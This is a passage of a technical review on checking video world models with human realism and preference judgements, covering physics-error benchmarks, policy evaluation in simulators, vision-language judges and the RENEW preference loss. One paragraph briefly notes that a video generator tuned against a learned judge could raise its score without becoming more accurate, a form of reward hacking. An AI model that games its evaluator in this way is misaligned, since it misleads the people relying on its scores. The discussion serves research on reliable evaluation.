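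Glitches are also common. Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees found at least one in 83.3% of the generated third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person ones. Objects often vanished or suddenly changed without a cause. The researchers chose source clips with a lot of physical interaction, so clips of a car on an empty road would probably contain fewer errors.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues support their claim with two earlier benchmarks, but neither supports it as well as *Physion-Eval* does. For *WorldModelBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,336 votes from 65 people on clips from 14 generators. Each vote covered picture quality, five physical laws and whether the clip followed its instructions. Even the best generator made objects deform or change size unnaturally in 12% of its clips and pass through each other in 11%. When Li and colleagues converted the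 votes into comparisons between two clips, voters agreed on the winner 70% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and voters miss it independently and equally often, each voter is right 82% of the time. Some of the disagreement may have been about picture quality, which the total score includes.

The other benchmark used a program instead of human viewers. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical experiments twice from three angles and had eight video models predict the last five seconds. The program compared where, when and how much things moved in the real and generated versions. On a scale where a second real take scores 100, the best model scored 29.5. A language model had the most trouble telling Sora's clips from real ones, but Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0, partly because it kept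 cutting to new camera angles.

Those models are old now, and the test had faults. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. Correcting these faults and changing the scoring altered the ranking of six newer models considerably. The benchmark is still good evidence that a clip can look real and be wrong, but it can't show how often a person would notice.

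Other researchers have asked people whether a clip is real or AI-generated. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) found that 87 people were right 60% of the time. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used clips of people speaking in public and found that viewers recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the generated ones. Spotting a generated clip is a different task from spotting an unreal rollout, because a generated clip of someone talking to a camera may break no physical law. Still, these results suggest that labellers can't count on a strange texture or an odd face to warn them that a clip is unreliable.

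### Errors of friction, weight and timing

Viewers in *Physion-Eval* were best at noticing errors in the motion of rigid objects and in changes of shape. They noticed fewer errors involving light or heat, and in first-person clips they were worse at noticing errors in friction and flowing liquids. They detected errors in fast processes more easily than errors in slow ones.

Some errors can't be seen by watching a rollout. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) gave four video generators the first frame of a robot video and stated a property that the frame didn't show, such as that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses or that a tape dispenser was extremely heavy. Annotators rated 47 of the 119 clips as mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of those 47 ignored the stated property. All four generators produced a plausible pour of tea that was far too runny. One generator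 accounts for 21 of the 34, often because its robot barely moved. Among the other three generators' plausible clips, 13 of 26 ignored the property.

The annotators could recognise these errors because they knew what the property was supposed to be, which a labeller comparing two clips often won't know. Suppose a crate weighs 30 kilograms, but the dynamics model moves it as if it weighed three. In one clip the robot shoves the crate quickly, and in the other it braces and pushes slowly. The labeller prefers the quick shove, which in reality would tip the robot over.

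The hairpin clip contains the same kind of error. The dynamics model has overestimated the tyres' grip, and nobody can see that in a picture. An experienced driver might recognise the clip as unrealistic if it displayed the car's speed.

### The same robot policies in a video model and in reality

Real trials can reveal errors that viewers miss. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind ran eight robot policies inside a video model on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored each eight-second rollout as a success or a failure. The team compared the results with real trials (more than 1,600 across the whole study). The video model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. When the team varied the background and the objects for a single policy, the correlation between predicted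 and real success rates was 0.86.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) also found that their model preserved the policies' ranking. The model reproduced the robot arm's movements well but had difficulty with the objects it touched.

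Wrong outcomes in individual rollouts affect preference queries much more than they affect averages over many rollouts. Suppose two policies really succeed 80% and 60% of the time, but succeed in only 60% and 40% of the video model's rollouts. The model ranks the policies correctly, even though at least a fifth of each policy's rollouts end with the wrong outcome. In a preference query, the labeller compares just two rollouts, so one wrong outcome can determine the answer.

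In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people grade each generated episode against the real ones. One of the four grades is for a stable, convincing video with the wrong outcome, which is the most dangerous case for a preference query. They found that a model's usefulness for testing policies depended mainly on whether long rollouts stayed faithful to the robot's actions, and less on how realistic the images looked in the short term.

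How well a simulator's results agree with real trials also depends on which policies the researchers test. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. Optimised queries are likely to contain such behaviour, so a high correlation for ordinary policies is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate on these queries.

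### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model answers written questions about images or video. It could screen clips before a labeller sees them, if it noticed the errors. Zhang and colleagues gave ten such models the same task as their untrained viewers:

| Judge | Score, filmed from outside | Score, first-person |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers | 25–37 | 48–62 |
| Best vision-language model | 19 | 10 |

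Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74% of the faulty third-person clips and 90% of the first-person ones. Showing the tested models more frames or letting them reason longer made little difference. Newer models have replaced most of them and may do better.

The wording of the question affects how well models spot implausible clips. Milkey and colleagues found that many of their ten models performed near chance when asked whether a clip was physically plausible. They then listed specific errors, such as objects vanishing or moving without contact, and told the models to ignore whether the robot had succeeded. This raised the best model's score from 0.55 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the clips. The same model scored only 0.57 at judging whether a clip respected the stated weight or thickness.

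These models are better at recognising whether an event took place. In *AxE* (2026), a vision-language judge agreed with people on 87% of 578 pairs of events. This may explain why GPT-5 could score robot trials successfully, since it had to decide whether the robot completed the task, not whether the physics was right. Good test scores still need checking, because *TRAVL* (2025) warns that models can beat chance on some benchmarks without seeing the video, by using the wording of the answer options.

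Li and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on their voters' labels, and it predicted physical errors more accurately than GPT-4o. They then adjusted a video generator to score higher with this model as the judge, and presented example clips that flickered less and followed instructions better. The generator learned from people's judgements only indirectly, and it could learn to raise its score without becoming more accurate, which is another form of reward hacking.

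### A preference loss for the dynamics model

*RENEW* does without a separate judge. The labeller says which of two rollouts is more realistic, and the answer trains the dynamics model itself. The loss is the one used for reward learning, with the return of each clip replaced by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the dynamics model assigns to it:

ℓ(A) = ln p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + ln p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) + …

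P(A judged more realistic than B) = sigmoid(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)).

For clips of a single transition, this reduces to p_A / (p_A + p_B). Suppose an agent in a maze pushes against a wall, and the model gives a 60% chance that it passes through and a 20% chance that it stays where it is. The predicted probability that the labeller finds staying more realistic is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. If the labeller chooses staying, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39, and training raises the probability of staying relative to passing through.

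The wording of the question is essential, because a labeller asked which rollout was better at the task might choose one that takes a shortcut through a wall.

The formula treats the more realistic outcome as the more probable one. This holds in a deterministic maze but can fail in a random environment. Suppose a car skids on a wet patch 3% of the time. The best fit to the answers makes p_A / (p_A + p_B) equal to the fraction of comparisons that A wins, so the model learns the correct 3% only if labellers pick the skid in 3% of comparisons. If they always pick the more likely outcome, they will never pick the skid, and training will push its probability towards zero. Realism queries could thus remove a rare hazard that the model had learned correctly from recordings. Asking whether an outcome is possible, instead of which is more realistic, would avoid this but would need a different loss.

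The procedure starts from an ensemble of dynamics networks that have already learned from recordings:

1. Measure the networks' disagreement at each state in a pool of valid starting states.
2. Draw starting states with probability proportional to that disagreement, and choose actions at random.
3. Sample K possible next states from the model for each starting state and action.
4. Ask the labeller for the most realistic one. This gives K − 1 comparisons, one against each of the others.
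5. Train on the answers, recompute the disagreement and repeat.

The program doesn't need the original recordings for this training, which helps if they are private or too large to keep. It looks for the uncertain transitions that a pessimistic method such as Sim-OPRL avoids. Like pessimistic methods, it can't detect errors that all the networks share.

The labeller can also choose only among outcomes the model generates, so if the model almost never produces a slide out of the hairpin, the labeller will rarely have the chance to correct it by choosing one.

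### How many comparisons it takes

Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained models from scratch on answers about randomly chosen transitions. In four small games, models trained on a million comparisons matched or beat models trained on 1,000 observed transitions. Both had very low error in a maze and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the models trained on comparisons did far better, so fewer than a million comparisons might have been enough there.

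An observed transition gives the model the entire next state, while a comparison gives it at most one bit. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured seven seconds per choice, so a million comparisons would take about 1,940 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Anyone who can safely record 1,000 transitions is better off recording them than replacing them with comparisons.

Correcting a partly trained model takes far fewer answers. In the maze experiments, each network first learned from 500 transitions and then received 1,600 comparisons. Each choice among four candidates gives three comparisons, so this takes about 530 choices. The table gives the percentage of transitions the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

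| Maze size | Before repair | Uniform querying | Querying by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

The improvement in the 10-by-10 maze is large enough to matter for making clips. If errors occur at the average rate, a 10-step rollout is entirely correct 27% of the time before the repair, 49% after uniform querying and 75% after querying by disagreement. The advantage of querying by disagreement shrinks from 6.8 points in the smallest maze to 1.7 in the largest, where the confidence intervals overlap. The query budget is fixed, so larger mazes get fewer answers relative to their size.

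On Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons about uniformly chosen states raised the model's prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while the same number about states chosen by disagreement reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that the error rose under uniform querying because training on transitions the model already predicted well can overwrite correct predictions, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

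Choosing by disagreement did worse than uniform querying in two control tasks with continuous states, which are closer to driving. On Acrobot, a swinging two-part pendulum, its final error with two candidates per question was 18.6, compared with 15.1 for uniform querying. The networks' disagreement was a noisier guide to their errors in these tasks. The two candidates also tend to be similar, because both come from the same bell-shaped distribution, so the answers carry less information. With eight candidates and far fewer training steps, choosing by disagreement did better than uniform querying on Acrobot, though both methods did worse than with two candidates.

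All the answers came from a synthetic labeller that knew the true next state, so it could rank two wrong predictions by a difference too small for a person to see. With such a labeller, the method is a weaker form of ordinary training on the true transitions, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments used small grid puzzles and simple control tasks. They measured prediction error and disagreement, but not whether a planner stopped exploiting the corrected model.

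### Dividing a budget of answers

A researcher who can pay for a few hours of labelling can ask which clip is better, ask which is more realistic, let the labeller decline to answer, or spend the money on more recordings instead. None of the studies above compares all four options on the same budget.

People have answered preference queries about simulated rollouts, most thoroughly in the Car Racing experiments of Kazantzidis and colleagues. Those answers can't correct the dynamics model, so collecting them is worthwhile only if the model is already accurate enough for the task.

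Human answers about realism have also been used to train models, but indirectly. Besides the voters in *WorldModelBench*, licensed drivers have judged simulated traffic and pilots have judged simulated encounters between aircraft, according to the literature review in *RENEW*. The traffic and aircraft projects both used the answers to train a reward for realistic behaviour. Only the synthetic results above support using realism comparisons to train a dynamics model directly. These comparisons make most sense for correcting gross errors in a model that is already mostly right, when recording more data is dangerous or impossible.

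A "cannot tell" answer takes almost no effort, but people use it less than they should. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers could label a clip real, generated or uncertain. They judged generated clips "uncertain" 5.8% of the time and "real" 33.9% of the time, so the option catches few of the errors that deceive people. It works better for visible faults, such as the hallucinated images that led the Car Racing labellers to skip some queries.

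The program has to distinguish "cannot tell" from "equally good". Recording both as a label of 0.5 would teach the reward model that a garbled clip and a clear one have the same return. In *Proprio* (2026), viewers who compared two videos generated from the same image mostly had no preference about visual quality, but in 67.9% of comparisons they favoured the new method's clip for physical plausibility. People can therefore report a tie on one question and still have a clear preference on another. *RENEW* found no consistent difference between leaving ties out and labelling them 0.5, but its ties were between predictions equally far from the truth. Skipped clips also show where the dynamics model needs more data.

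Collecting real transitions is the best-tested option and, where it is safe, almost certainly the best value. Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not test how many extra transitions would have corrected the model as much as their 1,600 comparisons did. In a maze, a few hundred steps could be enough, but for a car at the limit of its grip, collecting the data could mean hiring a test track and a professional driver.

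A single query could also combine two of the questions. The labeller would first say whether each clip could happen, then give a preference only if both could. DROPJ's safety questions have the same form and added less than a second to each query, so asking about realism would probably add little time. None of these studies has tried this. At the hairpin, it would help only if the labeller knew how fast the car was going and what its tyres could do.
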